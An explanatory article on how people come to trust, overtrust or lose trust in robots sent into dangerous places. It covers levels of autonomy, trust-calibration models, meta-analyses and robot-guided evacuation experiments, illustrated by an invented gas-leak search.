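# Trusting robots with control in dangerous places

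## What does it mean to hand control to a robot?

Fire services, armed forces and industrial firms send robots into places that could injure or kill a person, such as a building full of gas, a contaminated room or a mine after an explosion. The person who sends the robot lets it make some of the decisions. It may choose its route, test the air or turn back on its own, and the person may learn of a mistake too late to correct it. Research on this problem began with automated systems in workplaces and factories, where, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Robots in dangerous places raise the same problem, but their connection to the operator is less reliable and mistakes have worse consequences.

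In an invented example, a fire crew arrives late one evening at a single-storey printing works with a gas leak. The crew stays outside and sends in a wheeled robot with a camera and a gas sensor. One firefighter is the supervisor, responsible for watching the robot and stepping in if needed. Her tablet shows the robot's picture and readings. She marks six rooms to search, and the robot plans its own route between them. After the third room the radio fails, and the tablet freezes on a picture of a corridor.

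When a robot cannot continue safely or cannot reach a person, it follows its fallback, a default behavior that an engineer chose in advance. It might stop where it is, drive back to the last spot with a signal, or finish the search and bring the readings out. All of these have drawbacks, since the robot delivers nothing more if it stops and may do harm if it carries on with nobody to call it off.

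The supervisor has also lost most of her situation awareness, her knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. She can only guess the robot's current position from where it was last. If the picture returns and shows a wheel caught on a cable, she can take the joystick. Engineers call this a takeover, when a person resumes control from the robot. Under variable autonomy, decision authority moves between robot and person during a task, and either can start the change. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) reviews work in which some operators change the robot's level of autonomy on their own judgement, and one design in which the robot lowers its own level when its confidence in doing the task drops.

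Three common phrases describe the supervisor's role. She would have been in the loop if the robot had waited for her approval at every door. She was on the loop while she watched and could press stop. When the radio failed, she was out of the loop, with no part in the decision. Nobody planned that change. The stop button needs a working radio, so a crew that relies on the button also relies on the radio.

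### Autonomy belongs to a task

Autonomy means a robot's capacity to choose and carry out actions in a given task without a person commanding each one. A robot can therefore be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. The robot in the printing works steers, balances and plans its route alone, but it doesn't decide which rooms to search or whether the crew goes in afterwards.

Much of the literature nevertheless rates each robot as a whole on a single scale of autonomy. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, describe a range from teleoperation, where a person drives the machine from a distance, to full autonomy. A teleoperated robot needs a person's input during the entire task, as *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out, whereas a more autonomous one, such as a delivery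 robot, can take orders at intervals and work without oversight in between. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) adapts the definition by Beer and colleagues and measures autonomy by how far a robot can operate in its tasks without outside intervention. This definition allows for interaction, so a robot loses no autonomy by streaming gas readings to its supervisor throughout a task, but it loses some if she has to steer it round a pallet.

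*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) splits autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. Because the consequences of failure were so serious, a large team of engineers directed them in detail. It is a mistake to do the opposite and let a machine direct itself in a situation that exceeds its abilities. The paper also cites a US Defense Science Board task force, which found that a mission consists of many changing functions, each of which people and computers can divide differently. Engineers have numbered scales of automation for such divisions, but a single number for a whole robot gives little information about who decides what.

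People seem to divide work this way without instruction. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants played household robots and chose how independently to act in each sub-task. Throwing out rubbish and tidying toys made similar physical demands, yet some players gave up full autonomy for the rubbish because they sometimes needed a person to confirm that an object was rubbish. Since people played the robots, the study is evidence of how people think work should be divided, not of what machines can do. The same division applies to the gas leak, where driving to a valve is a separate task from judging whether it is the right one to close.

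A robot can also be autonomous from one party and dependent on another. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* takes this idea from the theorist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who holds that if an agent needs another agent's help to complete a task, it is not autonomous from that agent in that task, though it may be in others. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* applies the same idea to hospital robots, saying that developers should report what the robot can sense, plan and do; what its software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and may override the system. A fire service could ask its suppliers for the same information.

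Some scholars would drop the word altogether. Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives, whose paper the TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarises, call it misleading when someone else sets a machine's overall goals and limits. They have a point about everyday usage, where the word suggests a will of one's own. The narrower definition above doesn't imply this, so it can apply to a robot that chooses its route to a room someone else selected.

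### Three ways of being unsupervised

A robot with a named supervisor is still unsupervised if nobody is watching it, nobody can reach it, or nobody could act in time. Each of these problems needs a largely different remedy.

Suppose the radio in the printing works stays connected, but the supervisor turns away to brief a second crew. Nobody is watching the robot, but she can resume by looking back at the tablet.

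An operator's attention doesn't help once the communication link to the robot is lost. *TU Graz Develops Navigation System for Underground Rescue Teams* (Schoklitsch, 2026) describes how rescue teams face the same problem in tunnels, mines and underground stations when fire or an explosion knocks out phone signals, electricity and light. The team at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) developed its own radio network, which lets rescuers find their way and coordinate without outside communication.

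Finally, an attentive supervisor with a live picture may still be too slow to stop a robot that rolls over the edge of an inspection pit in half a second. The problem is clearest in spaceflight. Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's Remote Agent Architecture, software for directing distant spacecraft, which NASA designed to work without a person because commands from Earth would have arrived too late for urgent problems. On the ground, this limit is easy to overlook because a person is there watching a working screen.

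### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work on robots still relies on, Lee and See (2004) observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are necessary, because trust would hardly come up if the supervisor could see every room or if nobody stood to lose anything by a wrong reading.

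Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act, or doing what it says, with or without trust. Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. The sequence can break at several points. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a crew without protective suits may send in a robot that it thinks poorly of, because the alternative is to send nobody.

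Trustworthiness is different again. It is how well the robot in fact performs, whatever people believe about it.

Trust can also mean a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote. *Trust Us* combines the two accounts by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and that the result is trust as an intention. This would explain why a supervisor whose opinion of her robot hasn't changed might send it into an empty store room on its own but refuse to send firefighters into a cellar based on its readings.

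*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that studies measure well-judged trust and well-judged reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a machine's advice. Researchers cannot use such a count to distinguish a crew that trusts the machine from one that has no other option.

Overtrust means trusting a robot more than its performance in the situation warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less than that. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) gives two conditions for overtrust in a car: the driver trusts the system, and the system cannot handle the driving. The same conditions apply to the invented robot when it reports that a room is free of gas.

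| | The robot is right: no gas | The robot is wrong: gas |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor trusts the report | Trust fits: the crew goes in without delay | Overtrust: the crew walks into gas |
| The supervisor does not trust it | Undertrust: the crew loses time measuring again | Distrust fits: the crew stays out |

Lee and See give real cases of both overtrust and undertrust. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) links overtrust to lost safety and undertrust to lost efficiency. But in a gas leak, undertrust can also reduce safety, because a firefighter who repeats a robot's correct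 measurement by hand has to stand in the danger zone.

The table classifies single occasions, which can be misleading. Suppose, in another invented example, that the robot's "no gas" reports are correct 95 times in 100. A supervisor who expects about five false reports in a hundred and prepares for them has judged the robot well, even on a day when a report is false. A colleague who thinks the robot never errs overtrusts it on all hundred occasions, including the 95 when its report is correct. So neither an accident nor a clean record is enough to tell whether someone overtrusts the robot.

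The first supervisor has calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. They add that trust may respond too weakly to changes in capability, as when smoke blocks the camera's view and the supervisor's confidence barely drops. Trust may also be too general. For example, a supervisor might trust the readings from a robot's faulty gas sensor because the robot steers well.

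So the right level of trust is seldom the highest. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a questionnaire on trust in technology, treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. They generally recommend moderate-to-high trust. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb for usable products, but on Lee and See's diagonal, where trust matches capability, even moderate trust in a poor robot would be too much.

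### The supervisor and the evacuee

Two different people can hand control to the same robot. One is the supervisor, who delegates a task. She chose to send the robot, may have trained with it, and can stop it as long as the radio works. She also remains responsible. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that only people answer for the consequences and only people decide how much authority a machine receives.

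Suppose the invented case also includes a cleaner, who is still inside the printing works when the robot arrives and directs her over its loudspeaker to the rear exit. She didn't choose the robot, knows nothing of its record and has no stop button, and she is the one who could be hurt. If she obeys, she relies on the robot. She may do so because she trusts it, because she assumes the fire service backs it, or because she sees no other way out. Experimenters have staged evacuations to find out how people in her position behave.

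A firefighter who enters a building relying on the robot's readings is somewhere between the two. He belongs to the team that sent the robot, but he bears the risk himself. He is also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. If the readings show clean air but he smells gas at the door, the bias would make him more likely to trust the readings.

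### How much autonomy robots in hazardous work have

In 2025 and 2026, robots in hazardous work mostly move and sense with some independence or under remote control, while people decide what to do next. Much of the evidence comes from trials.

On 16 April 2026, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported a trial in an empty shopping unit, which tested whether robots could find their way through a building and detect, sample and clean up chemical, biological or radiological contamination. The environment department, Defra, paid for the trial. The firm Createc supplied control software for a drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles. Dstl describes the vehicles as "autonomous but can be switched over to remote control if required", an arrangement known as variable autonomy, and says they can climb stairs, open car doors and use tools. Other partners brought a drone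 that takes swabs and sprays decontaminant, and a ground vehicle with a robotic arm. Dstl says indoor spaces are difficult for robots because of poor light, obstacles and surfaces out of reach, and that airflow and same-coloured walls cause problems for drones. Its announcement does not include how often operators had to take over, which would be better evidence of the vehicles' autonomy than the word "autonomous".

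An earlier four-day Dstl trial on bomb disposal mixed different ways of controlling robots. According to ADS's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* (2025), sensors on robots made it possible to identify threats remotely and a robot dog was used to defuse bombs, while drones detected threats and people autonomously.

The closest real counterpart to the invented gas-leak robot is less autonomous. Researchers at TU Graz and their partners have built a four-legged robot that carries a fire service's standard measuring devices into the danger zone. The robot is remote-controlled and sends back readings and a camera image while the crew is still putting on protective gear, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Emergency Robot Detects Toxins Before Firefighters Enter a Building*. Gerald Czech of the Austrian Federal Fire Service Association says he would send it in first if an incident happened tomorrow.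 He is also one of its developers and a co-author, with Edlinger, Steinbauer-Wagner and others, of *Close the Valley of Death*, which describes field-ready systems as rare. The robot still needs better protection ratings, and the measuring devices need digital upgrades.

*On board drones or rovers* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a remote-controlled sensor system that picks out suspicious objects itself, such as drums or patches of powder, and then examines them by laser from a few metres away. In the printing works, the person chooses what to inspect and the robot finds the way, but here the machine makes part of that choice.

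An April 2026 opinion column in the Observer claims that wherever such robots work, they observe and people decide. That may be roughly right for the use of force, but it is too broad as a general rule. The column describes a robot dog that police in Nottinghamshire are testing, which enters armed sieges first while officers make every decision about force. But it also describes a police robot in Dubai that moves through crowds independently, and a robot that picks its own path among people is already making decisions that could hurt someone.

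## How does trust in a robot form, and how is it lost?

The supervisor at the printing works had an opinion of her robot before it reached the door, based partly on its performance, or what she had seen it do on earlier jobs. Performance is one of Lee and See's three bases of trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* summarises the other two as process, which is how the machine operates, and purpose, which is why someone designed it. The supervisor can seldom inspect the process, so she judges by how the robot seems to work. If it slows down at a doorway, she may think it is being careful when it is only short of computing power. Purpose can support trust in a robot with no record, since a machine built to find gas looks like a safer choice for a gas leak than one built to carry parcels.

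People also trust a robot because of who supplied it. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, interviewed members of the public in Bristol who had just worked with two unfamiliar robots. One reasoned that the university would not have brought the robots out if it expected them to fail. Another generally trusted engineers and thought the robots looked like little Mars rovers. A fire crew probably trusts its own service in a similar way. This trust is often sensible, but a supplier's reputation is no evidence that a particular robot's gas sensor still works.

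Trust in a robot also depends on the person. Psychologists distinguish dispositional trust, a stable tendency to trust more or less, from the trust a situation calls for and the trust someone learns through experience. *Agent-Based Simulation* cites research in which disposition predicts how much people trust a robot at first but matters less as they get to know it.

Soldiers' trust in robots can vary widely, as two military cases show. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for wounded soldiers. In 2007, the US military sent a combat robot called SWORD to Iraq. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not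 trust it to act safely.

### Which factors matter most

Hancock and colleagues wanted to know which of these influences is largest. They collected 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010 and pooled results from the 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments that reported enough data. Across the correlational studies, the mean correlation between trust and the factors studied was r = 0.26, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Across the experiments, the mean effect was d = 0.71, meaning that the groups compared differed in trust by about 0.7 standard deviations. By the paper's benchmarks, the correlation is medium-sized and the experimental effect is between medium and large.

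The robot mattered most to trust, and its performance (reliability, false alarms, failures) mattered more than attributes such as its personality, its closeness or its resemblance to a human.

| Factor | Correlation r, 2011 | Experimental effect d, 2011 | Correlation r, 2021 update (second-hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
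| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Environment: team and task | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

The 0.71 for performance and the near-zero effect for the person each come from only two experiments. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that the person is unimportant, since hardly anyone had studied training, workload or attitudes towards robots.

Their caution proved right. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update led by Hancock, kept the broad division into person, robot and context but found significant individual factors in all three, including the person. The figures in the last column come from *Agent-Based Simulation*, which uses them to test a computer model. It gives the number of pooled studies as 69 in one place and 142 in another, so the figures need checking against the original. The rise in the correlation for attributes from 0.03 to 0.45 needs particular care,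 because *Agent-Based Simulation* counts transparency and predictability as attributes, while the 2011 examples were mainly about a robot's looks, manner and distance. The safest finding is that performance comes first in both analyses.

The studies behind both rankings measured how much people trusted a robot, and a factor that raises trust in a good robot may raise it just as much in a bad one. The rankings therefore don't show how to get people to trust a robot as much as it deserves.

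Trust involves vulnerability, so it may depend on what a person stands to lose. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) sorted 21 studies from 2011 to 2020 by the kind of risk involved. Depending on the study, people relied on a robot of uncertain competence, gave a robot personal information, played games for money with one, or worked close to a large, heavy machine. The features tested, such as a robot's voice, reputation or way of moving, raised trust modestly overall, by about a third of a standard deviation after the team removed four extreme results.

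The average effect was largest, at 0.49, where people depended on a robot of uncertain competence, and smallest, at 0.13, near heavy robots. McKenna and colleagues conclude that builders who want trust should improve performance where users are unsure of it. Their statistics support this only weakly, because they found no reliable difference between the four kinds of risk (p = 0.53). The significant result came from testing whether the four averages, taken together, differed from zero. Only three studies of heavy robots remained in that analysis, so a fire service can learn little from it about trust under physical danger.

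### How trust changes with experience

A single trust rating at the end of an experiment doesn't show how the person's trust changed along the way. Two supervisors may both give a robot 7 out of 10, even though one has been gaining confidence all day and the other losing it. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) built a model to follow trust from task to task. They wanted it to match earlier findings that a person's trust depends on their trust a moment before, that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and that trust stabilizes with experience.

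The model keeps two running totals, a for successes and b for failures:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts can differ from person to person, as can the starting values of a and b, which represent the person's initial attitude. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a spread of likely values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its mean.

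Suppose the supervisor at the printing works starts with a = b = 2. For her, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3.

| What happens | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She receives the robot | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| It succeeds eight times | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| It fails once | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| It succeeds fifteen more times | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

After one failure, the robot needs 15 successes to regain the lost trust, nearly twice as many as it took to earn that trust in the first place. This result depends on weighting failures three times as heavily as successes, which is a steep ratio. Guo and Yang use weights of 50 to 20 in an illustration, and *Agent-Based Simulation* attributes a ratio of about 1.5 to the 2021 update.

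In the model, trust approaches a fixed value if the robot's reliability stays constant. For the robot in the previous section whose reports are correct 95 times in 100, this supervisor's trust would settle at about 0.86, below 0.95, because each failure counts three times. This is not necessarily undertrust. If a wrong report can kill someone and a correct one only saves a few minutes, she has good reason to give failures more weight.

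Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones. The drones were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable at detecting threats, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict each person's trust, the model used that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, plus the data from the other 38 people. Its predictions typically missed the person's rating by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang adapted the older ones to use only the robot's record of success and failure, leaving out behaviour such as a person's interventions.

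Most participants adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, but some, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, gave ratings that swung widely. Others were disbelievers, whose trust stayed low throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. A fire service that gave such a person a better robot would probably not raise their trust much.

A robot's failures may not always affect trust more than its successes do. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people could send a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. From the choices of 16 participants over 60 trials each, the team estimated how often people moved between states of high and low trust. After a success, someone with low trust moved to high trust with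 a probability of 0.21. After a failure, someone with high trust moved to low trust with a probability of 0.12 to 0.33, depending on whether the robot then explained itself, apologised or denied the mistake. These messages may have reduced the effect of the failures.

### What the Beta model leaves out

The formula gives the same final trust regardless of when a failure happens. If the supervisor's robot fails on its first task and then succeeds eight times, her trust ends at 0.67, just as it does when the failure comes last. But it first drops to 0.29, and at that point a real supervisor might leave the robot in the van and never see the eight successes.

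The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes, which is risky with equipment that wears out. Suppose the invented robot succeeds 80 times, then its gas sensor breaks and it fails the next five times. The supervisor's trust would still be 0.83, the same as after the first eight successes, because the long record of success outweighs the recent failures. A person who noticed five failures in a row would hopefully suspect a fault sooner than the formula would indicate one.

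Guo and Yang cite experiments published in 2013 by Munjal Desai and colleagues as evidence that the timing and size of a robot's errors affect trust. According to *Agent-Based Simulation*, the experiments showed that operators learn within about 20 interactions to match their trust to the reliability they observe, and that their accuracy depends on how clear the feedback is. A crew could get 20 interactions in a short training session, but not in one search of six rooms. If a sensor fails halfway through the search, the crew may leave before adjusting its trust.

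The model also leaves out the severity of a failure. It subtracts the same amount of trust when a robot overlooks a leaking cylinder as when it stops in front of a cardboard box. In the model, the person also learns at once whether the robot succeeded, which seldom happens at the printing works. When the robot reports a room free of gas, nobody knows whether the report is correct until someone measures again or something ignites. The model has no rule for a frozen tablet, because that is neither a success nor a failure.

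### Swift trust

Emergency crews often have to judge a robot without having seen how it performs. For example, a neighbouring brigade may bring one that nobody has worked with, and people have to decide within minutes whether to depend on it. In 1996, organisational researchers introduced the term "swift trust" for the provisional trust that lets members of a temporary group start work before they know each other. Milivojevic and colleagues apply the idea to teams of people and robots.

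Swift trust draws on prior information and assumptions, such as the supplier's reputation, a certificate or a stereotype about robots, and on what people can see at a glance. Neither is a reliable guide to performance. One participant in Bristol dismissed the robots as toys because they seemed to do little more than drive back and forth. People can also overestimate a robot. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of someone who imagines a search robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when its software only repeats a simple cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

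Under the Beta model, trust based on little evidence should be fragile. A supervisor who has just met a robot might start with a = b = 2, and one who has watched it succeed and fail many times might have a = b = 20. Both have a trust of 0.50. After one failure that adds 3 to b, the first supervisor's trust falls to 0.29 and the second's only to 0.47, because the failure makes up much more of the first supervisor's evidence.

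### A gas search with the link cut

The Bristol interviews were part of an experiment that closely resembles the printing works. In December 2023, Milivojevic and colleagues recruited 22 people at a former department store, including one police officer and one firefighter. Fifteen had no experience with robots and the rest had little. Each participant put on a hard hat and imagined being a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, working with two small wheeled robots, one marked red and the other blue.

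The search area measured about 200 square metres and contained ten codes for the participant to scan with a tablet. Five stood for undamaged valves and earned one point each. The other five stood for damaged pipes and earned five points each, but only if the participant called a robot over and waited ten seconds while it scanned a second code near the floor. Between calls, the robots circled the room in opposite directions.

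The robots worked throughout for half the participants, but for the other half they stopped responding from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet displayed a warning of a possible communications problem, and it showed a robot as unavailable if a participant called it. Both robots continued their rounds during this time. A message then appeared saying that communications were back, and the robots responded to calls again.

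Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Afterwards, those who had experienced the outage reported significantly less trust than those who had not. Their ratings of the robots' integrity and teamwork also worsened relative to the other group's. During the task, they sent each robot 17 or 18 messages on average, compared with five to seven in the other group, and scanned slightly more codes on their own (6.4 compared with 5.3). They also took longer, about eight and a half minutes instead of six and a quarter. But they completed about as many joint scans with the robots, apparently because they went back to do them once the link returned.

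In interviews, one participant described first suspecting a signal problem, or a robot too busy to answer two calls, and doubting its integrity only after the third or fourth refusal. Some people found the robots rude or selfish, while others assumed the robots were doing something more important. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." When the robots responded again, some participants regained part of their trust, and one put it at about half. Most thought a proper explanation could restore trust.

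Lower trust may have been reasonable here, since the robots had become less dependable. But it would be a mistake to doubt parts of a robot's work that a failure didn't affect. If the radio fails at the printing works, the supervisor has reason to doubt that the robot will answer her next command, but no new reason to doubt the gas readings it sent from the first three rooms.

The experiment had only 11 people in each group and no actual danger, so it cannot show how a trained crew would react in a real leak. Two hidden experimenters drove the robots, though no participant appears to have noticed. This made the outage identical for everyone but removed the odd mistakes that a real autonomous robot makes. The main statistical test also treated the before and after ratings as if they came from 44 different people. The second questionnaire came at the end, usually after the link had returned,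 so its scores mix the loss of trust with any recovery, and only the interviews separate the two.

### Why measures of trust disagree

Nearly all the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled measured trust by asking people about it once, after the interaction. Trust questionnaires can also differ in what they cover. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) used two in a pilot study with a small talking robot that had no hidden operator. One mostly covers how people judge the robot's performance, such as what percentage of the time it was reliable. The other is more about how they felt during the interaction, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy.

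The 29 participants solved puzzles with the robot in late 2025. For some, the robot offered encouragement and help when its software detected hesitation or frustration, while for the others it gave only basic guidance and answered questions. In five sessions the speech recognition failed so badly that no conversation was possible, and Heron and Lau left these out of their main analysis. Among the other 24 people, the encouraging robot scored 67 out of 100 on the questionnaire about feelings, against 39 for the plain one, and 77 against 59 on the questionnaire about performance. But puzzle accuracy was similar, at 66 per cent with the encouraging robot and 60 per cent with the plain one, a difference that could easily be chance.

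People had some reason to rate the encouraging robot higher than the plain one, because it also gave helpful guidance in more of its exchanges (84 per cent against 68 per cent). Its friendliness therefore did not necessarily win it undeserved trust. Its advantage in the ratings is also uncertain. When Heron and Lau put the five failed sessions back in, the advantage shrank to about seven points on both questionnaires, and the range of plausible values then included zero. The larger figures apply to a robot that can hear the person it is working with, which isn't guaranteed beside a fire engine.

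Questionnaires also have practical drawbacks. People understand the same words differently, and Webb and Hunt rule out survey questions that pop up during a dangerous mission. Researchers therefore look at behaviour, such as how often someone hands the robot a task or steps in. But behaviour shows reliance, which can occur without trust. In the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, participants whom the model placed in a state of low trust still sent the robot off alone about half the time. This earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery, because the robot succeeded three times out of four, gaining 50 points for a success and losing 100 for a failure. Steering it by hand earned a certain 30. The participants may not have worked this out, or they may have wanted to avoid the effort of steering.

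That team reports that its trust estimates agree with the ratings participants gave after each trial. But the model bases its estimates on people's choices, so it tends to count a decision to steer by hand as a sign of low trust, even if the person simply felt like driving.

Behaviour can be a misleading sign of trust. Participants in the Bristol experiment did more joint scans with the blue robot than with the red one, but most said this was because the blue robot was nearer, having set off in the same direction as they had. The extra messages during the outage are also ambiguous, since someone who presses a button repeatedly may have lost faith in the robot or may still expect an answer. Webb and Hunt describe a subtler measure from the same experiment, based on how closely a person's movements keep time with the robot's. It correlated with the change in trust for the robot that each person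 used most. They suggest that a computer could track this during a mission, but the result comes from one small experiment and has not yet been shown to hold for robots that drive themselves.

Physiological signals can be measured without anyone having to stop and answer questions. Webb and Hunt review work on brain activity, heart rate, sweating and eye movements. These signals mainly reflect arousal and attention, which have many causes. A smaller jump in heart rate during an accident may indicate trust in the machine, but Webb and Hunt also propose using heart rate to judge how dangerous the surroundings are. People may fix their eyes on something for longer because they feel secure or because they feel uncertain. A team that forms on the spot is also unlikely to have the sensors. Even if the firefighter at the printing works wore a heart monitor, a faster pulse would not necessarily mean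 he distrusted the robot, because carrying his breathing apparatus to the door would also raise it.

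## Will people follow a robot into danger?

Evacuation experiments measure how much people rely on a robot by recording which way they go when it directs them. In the best-known experiment, Paul Robinette and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) staged a fire and had a robot point people away from the door they had come in by. The participants were in a similar position to the cleaner at the printing works.

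### The Georgia Tech fire experiment

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who weren't told to expect an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. The robot led some volunteers straight there, but with others it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

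In the conference room, the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Behind the closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, with its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

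*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the team's own paper, reports that all 26 participants in the main study followed the robot. Half had seen it perform badly only minutes before, and the researchers had expected those people to ignore it. This is even more surprising because people tend to evacuate through the door they entered by, as team member Wagner points out in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

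"All 26" may leave out people who stayed in the room. The technology blog Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people took part, but the team excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room. If this is right, 26 out of 28 people followed the robot, which is still nearly everyone.

A more serious limitation is that the main study doesn't show anyone following a robot into danger. Georgia Tech describes the robot's destination as an exit, so a participant who went there would presumably have got out. The study shows that a robot's recent failure did not stop people from following it, but testing overtrust requires a robot that gives bad directions during the emergency.

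The remaining 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up conditions that came closer to this. For several, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Wagner's slides list five people with an "immobilized robot" and six with "incorrect guidance", apparently the dark room. That leaves five for the third condition, a "broken robot".

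In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, three left through the marked exit and two waited with the robot. Since everyone in the main study followed it, the 16 people in the follow-up conditions must have included all five who didn't, along with 11 who did.

| | Followed the robot | Took the marked exit | Waited with the robot |
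|---|---|---|---|
| Main study (26 people) | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up conditions (16 people) | 11 | 3 | 2 |

These totals don't show what each person did in the dark-room condition. The team's paper reports that a majority there did not take the safe way out, which was the way they had come in. If six people faced the dark room, a majority means at least four, and one or two of those may have stood waiting instead of heading for the furniture. This is the experiment's best evidence of overtrust, but it comes from very few people.

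Wagner's later group at Pennsylvania State University ran a larger physical experiment, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). They set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and report that 95.28 per cent followed. That percentage isn't a whole number of people out of 112, but it matches 101 out of 106, so the calculation probably leaves a few out. The experiment supports the finding that people readily follow a robot they can see in front of them. But following it to a distant exit isn't overtrust if the exit works.

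People have been less willing to follow some other physical robots. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021), a review, mentions another group's simulated evacuation in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a real robot.

### Virtual evacuations

People are much less willing to follow a robot on a computer screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find the exit of a virtual maze that resembled an office. Each participant did this twice, in different mazes, and chose before each round whether to use a robot guide. In the first round, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It performed the same way in the second round, but participants did not know it would.

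The experiment had two versions. In the first, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the second, they imagined an emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The figures for the second round include only people who had used the robot in the first.

| | Chose the robot in round 1 | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after a failure |
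|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at stake | 85% of 106 people | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Imagined emergency | 70% of 129 people | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In the imagined emergency, almost half of the robot's users stopped using it after a single failure. It made little difference whether it had taken a detour or stopped in the wrong place. Thirty-nine people had already declined to use the robot in the first round, and many participants said they did not want to trust a machine with their lives.

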